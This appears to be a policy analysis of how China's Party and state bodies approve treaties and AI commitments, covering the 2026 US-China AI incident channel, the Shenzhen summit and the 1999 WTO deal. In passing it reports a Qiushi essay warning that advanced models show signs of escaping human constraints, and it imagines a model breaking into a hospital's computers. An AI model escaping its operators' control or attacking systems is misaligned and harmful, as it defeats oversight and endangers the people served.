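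The foreign ministry takes part in nearly all the more formal agreements. In September 1951, the Government Administration Council, then China's cabinet, put all treaties under its management. The ministry's Department of Treaty and Law now concludes treaties and coordinates China's compliance with them. No published text requires the Party centre to approve a mere proposal. But if the ministry wants instructions from the centre, its Party leadership must first consider the request, at a meeting or by circulating the papers, and its top official normally signs the request.

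*Consultation* comes next. When a matter concerns several departments, their Party organisations submit a joint request under Article 10 of the 2019 regulation and name one as the lead. They are supposed to agree on the text beforehand. If they cannot, Article 18 requires them to explain the disagreement to the higher body. Under Article 13, serious disagreement over a major decision is also a reason to ask for instructions.

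These rules are useful to an agency that expects to bear the burdens of a treaty. On paper, an industry ministry that objects to an inspection clause can have its objection put before the leaders, even when the foreign ministry leads the talks. Officials may not dare to use that right, since a recorded objection may be awkward for someone who already knows what Xi wants.

The *negotiating mandate* comes from the State Council, which examines and decides on the Chinese draft. The texts don't clearly require the Party centre to approve the mandate too, but it is reasonable to infer that its approval is needed for any treaty that affects vital interests. Officials must request approval before they act, and tabling a draft that offers to limit a weapon or open a market is already an act with consequences. Article 29 allows oral requests when a matter is urgent or still at an early stage, with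 a written request to follow, so Wang Yi could ask Xi in person and get his agreement to explore a treaty months before any written request exists.

*The Party's decision* then follows roughly the same written procedure for a treaty as for a domestic reform. Requests normally go up one level at a time, and each covers a single matter. The Party's General Office receives those addressed to the centre. At each level, the staff usually draft a proposed answer and the responsible leader decides. An intermediate body that passes a request upward must study it and add a recommendation.

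Article 11 also allows coordinating bodies to answer requests within their own authority, so the answer to a ministry's request may come from the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. No published rule specifies which treaties must go beyond the commission.

The regulation sets no general deadline for an answer, but leaders should handle urgent requests as fast as possible and meet any deadline that applies. The 2022 Treaty Measures, by contrast, set time limits for many of the state's steps, such as starting negotiations, signing and filing. A foreign delegation that has waited months without explanation is therefore more likely to be waiting for a political decision than for legal review.

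It is unclear whether the Party centre decides before the State Council review or alongside it. When Party and state organs submit a request together, they generally address it to both the higher Party body and the higher state body, and under Article 21 the Party body leads in handling it. If ministries submit treaties this way, a single request starts both procedures, and the State Council already knows the Party's view when it examines the draft. This is an inference from general rules, but it is consistent with Premier Li Qiang's membership of the Politburo Standing Committee, which makes him unlikely to reject a text that the Party centre has approved.

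The review still serves a purpose, because the state's lawyers look for different problems. Before a treaty is signed, legal staff in the departments concerned check its provisions and consult the Ministry of Justice if they find a conflict with Chinese law or China's existing treaties. In a research opinion on the draft Foreign Relations Law, the NPC Standing Committee's constitution office describes checking a treaty against the constitution as an established part of the procedure, for which Article 30 of the law now provides a statutory basis. Since Article 1 of the constitution is about Party leadership, a lawyer could in principle object to a treaty that gave foreigners authority over Party organs, though there is no known case of this.

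Talks often change the text. Major changes to the Chinese draft must go back to the State Council. Article 13 of the 2019 regulation similarly requires lower Party bodies to ask again when a policy needs adjusting as they carry out the centre's decision, though they needn't repeat a question that a higher body has clearly answered. The delegation can therefore presumably settle wording within an approved draft, but it has to go back for anything the leaders did not approve.

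Neither rule defines a major change, so a great deal depends on how the ministry worded its request. If the ministry asked the Party centre to approve notification "within 24 hours", then moving to 72 hours changes something the leaders agreed to. If it asked them to approve "prompt" notification, the delegation can probably choose the number itself. A foreign negotiator who knows that a detail matters should raise it before the ministry submits its request.

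At *signature*, the duty to report is clearest for agreements that take effect on signing, because the Party centre has nothing left to approve afterwards. If a treaty still needs ratification, one could read the Measures as allowing a report between signature and ratification. That would be odd, because the leaders would be considering a text that China's representative had already publicly endorsed, and it would not fit the Party rule on asking first.

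### Whether the legislature has ever refused a treaty

After signature, some treaties go to the NPC Standing Committee for ratification. The 2022 Treaty Measures require this for ten types of treaty. The 1990 law listed only six, but the last was a catch-all. No published rule requires the Party centre to approve the vote itself. But the committee's Party group answers to the centre, and the State Council is very unlikely to submit an important treaty that the leaders have not approved.

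There is no public record of the committee voting down a treaty. The closest thing to an official statement is a research opinion from its constitution office, which reports no known violation of the constitution in any treaty that China has joined. This finding doesn't show that those treaties were good policy, and it leaves out any that the committee might have refused.

The committee can reject a government proposal. In April 1999, an amendment to the Highway Law that would have replaced road tolls with a fuel tax fell one vote short of a majority. The committee passed it six months later. This case is rare and concerned a domestic tax, but it weakens the argument that members are unable to vote no.

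When a treaty runs into difficulty, the process seems to stop without a vote. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in October 1998 but has never ratified it. It has also signed but never ratified the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. The legislature did not publicly reject either treaty. Leaving a treaty unratified is easier for the leadership than rejecting it, because China can keep saying that it is studying the matter and no official has to defend a vote.

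The committee can also limit what it accepts. When it approved the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights in 2001, it attached a statement that China would apply the article on trade unions consistently with its constitution and labour laws. The wording of the ratification decision therefore deserves more attention from a foreign government than the size of the majority.

After the committee votes, the remaining steps are formal. The president signs the instrument of ratification, the foreign minister countersigns it, and the committee publishes the treaty in its bulletin. The foreign ministry then registers the treaty with the United Nations. The Party has little need for a role at this stage, and no published text gives it one.

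### A hypothetical agreement in three forms

Suppose China and the United States promise to notify each other within 24 hours of a serious accident involving an AI system. The terms of this hypothetical agreement differ from those of the real AI incident channel of September 2026. The two governments could make this promise in a leaders' statement, an intergovernmental agreement or a ratified treaty.

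As a *leaders' statement*, the promise would be a sentence or two in a text that the two presidents issue after a summit. If it is purely political, it falls outside both the Treaty Procedure Law and the 2022 Treaty Measures, so neither the State Council nor the legislature has to act. The Party regulation still applies, but in practice the approval would come from Xi, since he would have to agree to the sentence before speaking it. This form is the quickest and needs the fewest signatures, but the public would see only the statement.

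A text can be legally binding even if the governments that sign it call it a statement. In 1994, the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement, even though Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. If Beijing and Washington want only a political promise, they should write that the two sides "intend to" notify each other, and avoid "shall".

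The *intergovernmental agreement* would be made in the names of the two governments, and the foreign ministers would probably sign it. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry and the ministries that oversee AI would agree on a draft, their lawyers would check it against Chinese law, and the State Council would examine it. Because a serious AI accident is a security matter, the ministries would almost certainly have to report the agreement to the Party centre. After signature, the State Council would approve the agreement or put it on file, depending on what it had prescribed and what the two sides had agreed.

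The legal check could cause trouble here if the accident happens in a state laboratory and the details are a state secret. China's secrecy law punishes anyone who sends secret material abroad without permission from the competent authority. An unconditional duty to notify Washington within a day might therefore conflict with existing law, in which case the agreement would need ratification after all. The drafters could avoid this by adding that each side will give notice "in accordance with its domestic law". But that phrase would let either government withhold news of the accidents the other most wants to hear about, so an American negotiator should probably prefer ratification, even though it is slower.

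A *ratified treaty* would go through the same preparation, followed by a vote in the legislature, publication and an exchange of instruments. Even if the two sides agreed that China would ratify the text, the president of the United States could accept it as an executive agreement, without a Senate vote. Article 10 of the Treaty Procedure Law covers such cases, in which the two countries have different domestic requirements. Each country completes its own, and the agreement takes effect after they notify each other.

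Where the treaty applies within China would also need to be settled. Local governments cannot conclude treaties without authorisation, so a city such as Shenzhen could not make the promise on its own for the companies based there. The State Council can give notice that a treaty applies to Hong Kong if it concerns diplomacy or defence, or if its nature requires it to cover the whole country. An accident at a Hong Kong university would fall under the agreement only if Beijing had applied it to Hong Kong on one of these grounds. Accidents inside the PLA are harder to cover because Article 46 of the 2019 regulation lets the Central Military Commission make its own rules on requests and reports, so the civilian procedure may not show who in the military has agreed to the notification duty.

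All three forms would probably need a decision from the same few people. The treaty adds legal obligation and a longer public record. More officials and lawyers would also read its text, and any of them might notice that the responsible agency cannot meet the 24-hour limit.

### Party approval in international law

Under international law, Party approval is neither necessary nor sufficient to bind China. A treaty binds states. The preamble to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) describes treaties as a means of cooperation among nations "whatever their constitutional and social systems". China joined the convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

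Article 7 sets out who can represent a state in concluding a treaty. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can perform every act needed to conclude one without showing written authority, known as full powers. Others generally need to produce full powers, unless the states concerned evidently meant to do without them. The article does not list Party offices, so Xi can bind China because he is president, not because he is general secretary. Wang Yi can sign as foreign minister, but a future director of the Commission Office who held no ministerial post would normally need full powers, despite outranking the foreign minister.

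Other countries can still accept a Party leader's signature. Leonid Brezhnev signed the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences as general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party. He was then neither head of state nor head of government, but both the United States and the Soviet Union treated his signature as the Soviet Union's. Someone who holds only a Party office can therefore sign a treaty if both sides intend that person to act for the state.

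Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. If the Party centre turned against the hypothetical AI treaty after signature, China could lawfully refuse to ratify it. Until China announced that decision, it could not take steps that would make the treaty pointless, but it would have no duty yet to send the notices the treaty requires.

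Under *Article 27*, a state cannot use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. An internal Party rule is an even weaker excuse. If China failed to report an accident because the Party centre had not answered a request for instructions in time, it would still have breached the agreement. Article 31 of the Foreign Relations Law could create a similar problem, because it bars China from carrying out treaties in ways that undermine its sovereignty, national security or public interests. Chinese officials may have to follow that provision at home, but it does not release China from its obligations to other states.

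*Article 46* contains the one exception that might help a government whose representative signed without permission. A state can claim that its consent was invalid if giving it violated the state's internal law on who may conclude treaties. The rule must have been of fundamental importance, and the violation must have been "manifest", meaning objectively evident to any other state acting normally and in good faith.

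China would have difficulty using this exception if a foreign minister signed a treaty that the Party centre had never approved. A violation of Party rules that foreigners cannot read would hardly be evident to them. China's best argument would rely on the constitution, which is public and fundamental and establishes the Party's leadership in Article 1, and on the duty to report in the 2022 Treaty Measures. But Article 1 doesn't require approval of any particular treaty. The Measures require a report only for vital interests, and a foreign government cannot tell whether a treaty met that test or whether a ministry sent the report.

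Nigeria made a similar argument against Cameroon about a maritime boundary declaration that the two countries' heads of state had signed in 1975. It claimed the declaration was invalid because the Supreme Military Council, through which the military then ruled Nigeria, had never approved it. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2002, holding that a limit on a head of state's authority is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised it, and that states have no general duty to keep track of each other's constitutional changes. A Chinese claim based on an unpublished Party regulation would probably fail for the same reason.

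Other governments therefore do not legally have to prove that the Party approved a treaty in order to hold China to it. They still have practical reasons to find out whether it did, because a signature that the Party centre did not support would put Chinese officials under conflicting duties, and those officials depend on the Party for their careers.

### What differs from cabinet approval

Much of this would be familiar to a diplomat from a parliamentary democracy. In Britain, the cabinet or one of its committees normally agrees to an important treaty before anyone signs it. Their discussions are secret, and the records usually stay closed for about twenty years. Like Party approval, cabinet approval has no standing under the Vienna Convention. A foreign secretary who signed without it would in most cases still bind the country, but would have to answer to cabinet colleagues.

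Secrecy and prior political approval therefore do not make the Chinese system unusual. Nor does party control of the outcome, because a British government with a large majority can usually rely on its members of parliament. A 2010 act requires ministers to lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. The House of Commons can block ratification by voting against it repeatedly, but it never did so in the act's first ten years.

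The difference is that a British cabinet can lose the vote in Parliament. In November 2018, Theresa May's cabinet approved the agreement on leaving the European Union. The Commons, which had a special vote on the agreement by law, rejected it three times in early 2019, with many of May's own MPs voting against it. The Chinese legislature is led by the same Party whose centre approved the treaty, so its members have no independent political base from which to oppose it. They can vote no, as some did over the fuel tax, but they cannot replace the leaders who made the decision.

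Tuoi Tre News' *Communist Party of Vietnam's Secretariat warns against signing impractical international commitments* (2025) describes a system closer to China's. In a directive of 24 December 2025, the Vietnamese Party's Secretariat warned against signing international commitments that the country could not realistically carry out, as part of a wider effort to strengthen the Party's oversight. A ruling party may therefore want to review treaties for an administrative reason, because ministries tend to sign agreements that others have to implement. The Chinese rule that makes ministries explain their disagreements could serve the same purpose.

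Foreign governments also learn much less from the Chinese process. The day after May's cabinet approved the withdrawal agreement, the minister responsible for leaving the European Union resigned in protest, and the EU knew at once that the deal was in danger. A Chinese minister who thought a treaty unworkable could record an objection in the request to the Party centre, but would be very unlikely to resign publicly over it. When the treaty was signed, Washington would be unable to tell whether the whole leadership supported it or Xi had approved it over the objections of three ministries.

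## Which Party bodies handle commitments on AI

No Party body is in charge of AI as a whole, and China has sent a different kind of official to almost every major negotiation about it. A vice-minister of science represented China at the first global AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Six months later, the head of a foreign ministry department led the Chinese side in AI talks with the United States in Geneva. In September 2026, a vice-premier who handles the economy discussed AI incidents with the US Treasury secretary.

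The Party divides its commissions by field of policy, and AI falls into several fields. The industry ministry sees a language model as a product, while the censors see it as a source of speech that they cannot fully predict. Soldiers can use the same model to choose targets, and criminals can use it to hack a bank. Seven state agencies jointly issued China's first rules for generative AI services in July 2023, including the cyberspace regulator, the economic planners, the science ministry and the police.

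### Six commissions with a claim

Six Party commissions could each claim responsibility for part of an AI agreement. No published rule divides that responsibility among them, so the last column of this table is inferred from what each commission does in other areas.

| Commission | Leader | Agencies it mainly works through | Likely part of an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Xi Jinping | Foreign ministry | The diplomatic text and anything negotiated at the United Nations |
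| Central Science and Technology Commission | Ding Xuexiang | Ministry of Science and Technology | Limits on research, exchanges between laboratories |
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Xi Jinping | Cyberspace Administration of China | Testing and registration of models that the public uses |
| Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission | Xi Jinping | Economic planning agency, commerce ministry | Chips, computing power, anything exchanged for trade concessions |
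| National Security Commission | Xi Jinping | Ministries of state security and public security | What counts as a threat, and what China may disclose |
| Central Military Commission | Xi Jinping | Its own departments, with the defence ministry as public face | Weapons, military command, accidents in military laboratories |

Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, leads the science commission. The Party created it in March 2023 and made the Ministry of Science and Technology its working office. An agreement to limit dangerous research would fall mainly within the commission's field. But the Party set up the commission largely to make China less dependent on foreign technology, so its staff would probably resist any limit that seemed to slow Chinese laboratories more than American ones.

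The cyberspace commission has the most direct authority over AI companies. Its staff office is also the Cyberspace Administration of China, a state regulator, and companies must register public-facing models with it before launch. If China promised that developers would test models before release, the regulator could build on this procedure. But much of the procedure checks for forbidden political content in a model's answers, which reveals little about whether the model could escape its operators' control.

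He Lifeng runs the office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission. He is also a vice-premier, a Politburo member and China's lead trade negotiator with the United States. The commission's claim to a role in AI commitments comes from what governments bargain over when they discuss AI, above all advanced chips. It has no obvious expertise in AI safety.

In May 2023, Xi chaired a meeting of the National Security Commission that called for better governance of AI security. The commission rarely publishes its decisions. Its most likely effect on an agreement would be to rule some information too sensitive to share, and a foreign delegation might never learn that the objection came from the commission.

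Any promise about military laboratories or the command of nuclear weapons would fall to the Central Military Commission, which answers only to Xi.

Xi can settle any dispute among the six commissions if he hears of it. The more likely problem is that one commission's officials will negotiate a promise that another's have to keep. For example, if He Lifeng agreed that the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models, the Cyberspace Administration and several laboratories would have to supply the methods, and the security ministries could object.

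Even on safety testing, foreign governments have no single Chinese counterpart. Britain and the United States each set up one AI safety institute in 2023. In February 2025, China instead presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities, laboratories and state research institutes.

### What Chinese leaders promised before 2026

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. China issued this list of principles on its own, so no other government can hold China to it as part of a bargain. The initiative calls on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also opposes technological barriers, which in practice means American export controls, and supports discussing a new international AI body within the United Nations framework.

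A month later, Xi and President Joe Biden met in California and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. This led to the Geneva meeting of May 2024. The foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science, planning, industry and cyberspace agencies. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

The most specific commitment came on 16 November 2024 in Lima, where Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. The commitment is political and has no means of verification. China probably gave up little by making it, since there is no sign that Beijing ever wanted to let a machine make that decision. Still, Xi accepted the point only two months after Chinese diplomats at a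 multilateral conference in Seoul had declined to endorse a declaration on military AI that contained a similar passage.

On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions, members hear a lecture from an expert and then a speech from Xi. They don't formally decide anything, but ministries treat the speech as a statement of Xi's priorities. Most of this speech was about development, including self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software. Xi also called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Such systems matter for any international agreement on AI accidents, because the Chinese government can't warn other governments about incidents it doesn't know about.

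At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to host it in the city. Xi promoted the idea to other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea that autumn. At the end of 2025 it was still a proposal, with no charter in force. A charter would almost certainly be a treaty, unlike everything else in this record, so the clearest sign that China had bound itself would be a decision by the NPC Standing Committee to ratify it, as the committee did with the mediation organisation's convention.

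### The New York talks

Serious US-China talks on AI resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan on 20 September.

Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to be a national security event. He described this as a channel of communication and nothing like a treaty. Greer said the talks would not cover export controls on AI chips or chipmaking equipment, the controls Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

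The Chinese side did not answer that day. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. According to Stanciuc, the official Chinese readout listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal. This response would be expected if He had no authority to accept a new commitment during the talks. It would also fit a decision to save the announcement for Xi, who was due at the White House four days later.

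Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 24 September a commerce ministry spokesperson called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, which had just completed its eighth round. He mentioned AI after tariffs, the new trade and investment councils and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. Officials from the two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, so the meeting was the first only under that mechanism. The two governments seem to have started again in a new forum instead of reviving the one the foreign ministry had led.

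### What the Washington summit agreed

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the second day, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House that day while Trump resisted curbs, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's description of China's position.

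The summit produced an agreement on AI, listed seventh of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two sides agreed to establish a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The World AI Cooperation Organization is not on the list.

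The agreed wording is weaker than Bessent's proposal. He had asked for each side to notify the other when an accident happened, but the published text provides only for a channel and leaves open whether anyone must use it. The text also drops his threshold of a national security event without replacing it. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

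A small difference in the Chinese text may also matter. The two heads of state endorsed the results of the trade consultations and gave "instructions that they be implemented", while the passage on AI uses the phrase "the two sides agree" and includes no such instruction. Officials used to acting on instructions from above might notice the omission, although the drafters may have meant nothing by it, and Xi could have given the instruction in private.

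At the same summit, the two militaries separately promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Xinhua listed this promise after the eight numbered items, alongside cooperation on finding the remains of missing American servicemen. The promise does not mention AI, and the description of the AI channel does not mention the armed forces, so if a Chinese military AI system malfunctioned near an American ship, it isn't obvious which arrangement would apply, if either. The AI channel came out of talks led by a civilian vice-premier, while the Central Military Commission would be responsible for the memorandum.

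### "AI" and "super intelligence"

The two governments published slightly different versions of what they agreed in Washington. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit calls the new forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the line a channel for "SI incidents". ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and the Chinese one uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI".

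According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Chinese official texts give little support to this. Xinhua's list of outcomes does not use the term. In November, Xinhua's Chinese-language readout of the Shenzhen summit used the usual term for artificial intelligence for Xi's remarks and *chaoji zhineng* ("super intelligence") for Trump's. Beijing seems willing to let Trump use the term without adopting it.

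For the American government, only the name has changed. Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to a second White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). But elsewhere, people use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. A Chinese official who read about a channel for super intelligence incidents could reasonably conclude that it did not cover an ordinary model that had broken into a hospital's computers. A more formal agreement would need to define the term and have matching Chinese and English texts.

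The dates also differ. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", so a meeting in late October would have counted. The Chinese text puts it "in November 2026".

### The Shenzhen meeting

In a dinner speech in New York on 10 November, before the leaders met again, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgment in command. A Chinese report of the speech, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026), says the American side hoped to build the incident channel with China, so the channel was apparently not yet operating seven weeks after the Washington summit. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds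 Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Xi and Trump met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit. It was their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The official English account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against its safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The phrase about human control comes almost word for word from the initiative he announced in 2023. The Chinese readout adds only that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a field for more cooperation.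 In both versions, the only new step the two sides agreed on was to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

The American accounts go further. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Trump described a shared opinion about something undefined, although the headline presents it as an agreement.

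The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he put it more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

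| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", by agreement of both leaders | "AI", except when reporting Trump's words |
| Next round of the dialogue | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Guardrails (Shenzhen) | Both leaders favour "at least minimum guardrails" | No mention of guardrails; Xi calls for coordination and human control |
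| Military decisions (Shenzhen) | A human must be involved | No mention |

The official readouts therefore don't confirm that China agreed to minimum guardrails, but they don't show that Trump invented the exchange either. Xi's sentence about human control is close to what a minimum guardrail might be, and he may well have nodded when Trump said something similar. But Trump had misdescribed China's position on this subject in September, and a Chinese official who wanted to know what Xi had promised would look in the Chinese readout, which contains no commitment to minimum guardrails.

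Bessent's claim about military decisions needs even more caution. Both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons agreed in Lima, but China published nothing on military AI in Shenzhen. The four officials Xinhua names as attending with Xi there (Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming) are all civilians. Xi could have made the promise anyway, as chairman of the Central Military Commission. But until a Chinese text records it, it is safest to assume that China's only specific commitment on military AI is the 2024 one on nuclear weapons.

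The November round of the AI Dialogue is also unconfirmed. Neither Xinhua's two accounts of Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview on his return mentions a session. The omission is more significant because the commerce ministry did announce, on the day of the summit, that another new body, the Board of Trade, which negotiates tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. AI experts may have met privately in Shenzhen, the governments may have treated the leaders' own conversation as the November exchange, or the round may have been delayed. Trump and Xi were due to meet once more in mid-December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, which would be an obvious occasion to announce a new date.

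### Why the economic team ran the talks

The simplest explanation for He Lifeng's role is that Trump gave the subject to Bessent. Chinese protocol matches officials by rank and portfolio, and He Lifeng was already Bessent's counterpart in a mechanism that met regularly. On this view, Beijing did not decide that AI is an economic matter. If a future president gave AI to the secretary of state, responsibility for it in Beijing might return to Wang Yi.

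A second possibility is that Beijing preferred this arrangement, because officials who negotiate tariffs and rare earths are well placed to ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety. Greer's refusal to discuss chip controls suggests that the Americans expected this. Washington tightened those controls again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but neither Chinese readout mentions a complaint from Xi. Either Xi did not link chip controls to safety, or Xinhua omitted it.

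One clear advantage of the choice for the United States is He Lifeng's seniority. The department head who led the Chinese delegation in Geneva was several levels below anyone who could decide, whereas He is on the Politburo and runs the office of a commission that reports to Xi. He can probably take a question to Xi without going through Wang Yi's Commission Office, so outsiders may learn little from the usual route for foreign policy papers about how China decided on the incident channel.

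It also has drawbacks. He Lifeng cannot give orders to the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of State Security or the armed forces, which are the bodies most likely to hold the information an alert would contain. The official accounts of the New York talks name no one from these bodies, though some of their staff may have attended at working level. If these bodies took no part in designing the channel, they may see it as the trade negotiators' project and give it little help in an emergency. Whether they would answer quickly depends on how fast the system as a whole works.

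A trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks. The tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed and the two sides stopped holding economic consultations, the AI talks would stop too, unless the Dialogue had its own staff and calendar by then.

There are some signs of this. The Washington list puts the Dialogue in a separate item from trade. China's foreign ministry issued the summit's results, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In the same report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable and institutionalised. Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Cai Qi, a deputy chairman of the National Security Commission, all sat with Xi in Shenzhen, so the foreign policy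 and security hierarchies at least know what the economic team has been discussing. Xinhua's list of those present does not include Ding Xuexiang, whose commission oversees AI research.

### The *Qiushi* essay

*Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, offers some of the best evidence of what people near the top of the Party think about AI risk. In November 2026, it published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, which warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

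Editors at *Qiushi* do not print arguments that the leadership has ruled out, so the essay shows that a Chinese official can now raise loss of control as a serious danger without political risk. This is a change from September, when Chinese state-backed media dismissed similar warnings from Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, as fearmongering designed to help the United States. The two positions are compatible, since a Party theorist can believe both that AI might escape control and that American companies use this fear to hold China back.

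The essay is not binding. It is not a Party regulation, a reply to a request for instructions or a decision of any commission, and no official will face discipline for ignoring it. Articles in *Qiushi* under Xi's own name carry much more weight, because Party members have to study them and ministries cite them when they draft policy. Other essays sometimes prepare readers for a decision the leaders have already made and sometimes present one side of an argument the leaders have not settled, and outsiders find it very hard to tell which.

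A change in what officials have to do would be better evidence. Xi asked for monitoring, warning and emergency response in April 2025, a year and a half before the essay appeared. If the leadership shares the essay's fears, one would expect binding rules that require laboratories to tell the central government when they lose control over an AI system, and a named office in Beijing with authority to pass the report to Washington.

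## How fast China can commit

Past cases suggest that China's leaders can decide on an international commitment within months once the general secretary wants a result, and that the formalities afterwards seldom hold up an important agreement. The weak point is how quickly officials communicate in a crisis, and a warning about a dangerous AI system would depend on that communication.

### The WTO deal of 1999

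China applied in July 1986 to rejoin the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced in 1995. It did not settle terms with the United States until 15 November 1999. Some of the delay came from the Tiananmen crackdown, which interrupted the talks, and from Washington later raising its demands. Most of the rest came from Chinese ministries that wanted protection from foreign competitors. *Behind China’s World Trade Organization agreement with the USA* (Lai, 2001) reports that a State Council group was supposed to reconcile the ministries, but it lacked the power to do so and closed in 1998.

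The leadership then took over and decided in a few months. *China and the WTO* (Fewsmith 1999) reconstructs the decision from anonymous interviews with Chinese observers. President Bill Clinton wrote to Jiang Zemin in November 1998 and twice in February 1999, urging a quick agreement. Fewsmith infers that the Politburo held an enlarged meeting late that February, with all the major bureaucracies represented, and approved broad concessions. In June, several people told him that the leaders had cut some ministries out of the preparations, but those he interviewed in October denied it.

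Premier Zhu Rongji took the offer to Washington in April. Clinton turned it down on the evening of 7 April because his domestic advisers expected Congress to reject any deal that did not give American industries more protection. The *Joint United States-China Statement* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 1999), issued the next day, welcomed "significant progress" but recorded no agreement. American negotiators then posted a 17-page list of China's concessions online.

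That list badly damaged Zhu. Ministries that had kept quiet while Jiang supported the talks could now see what they stood to lose, and so could the public. Lai reports that six ministries and a State Council bureau asked who had decided on the concessions and why nobody had consulted them. Online critics called Zhu a traitor. The Belgrade embassy bombing on 8 May then stopped the WTO talks for four months.

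At a Politburo meeting soon after the bombing, according to Fewsmith's sources, Li Peng accused Zhu of failing to ask the central leadership for instructions, and Jiang agreed. In Lai's account, Jiang told the Politburo that Zhu had stayed within its bottom lines and that the Politburo was responsible for the result. Both accounts are second-hand, and Jiang may well have said both things at different times. Fewsmith concludes that Zhu exceeded his instructions only slightly, if at all, and took the blame for Jiang's policy. Chinese officials can evidently be blamed for doing what the leadership approved.

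Fewsmith thinks Jiang regained full control only in September, when the Central Committee met. That month, senior leaders concluded that membership would do more good than harm, and Jiang and Clinton agreed to resume the talks. Progress was still slow. When the two trade ministers met, the Chinese side disputed the American list in 15 areas, including whether foreigners could own 51 or only 49 percent of a telecommunications company.

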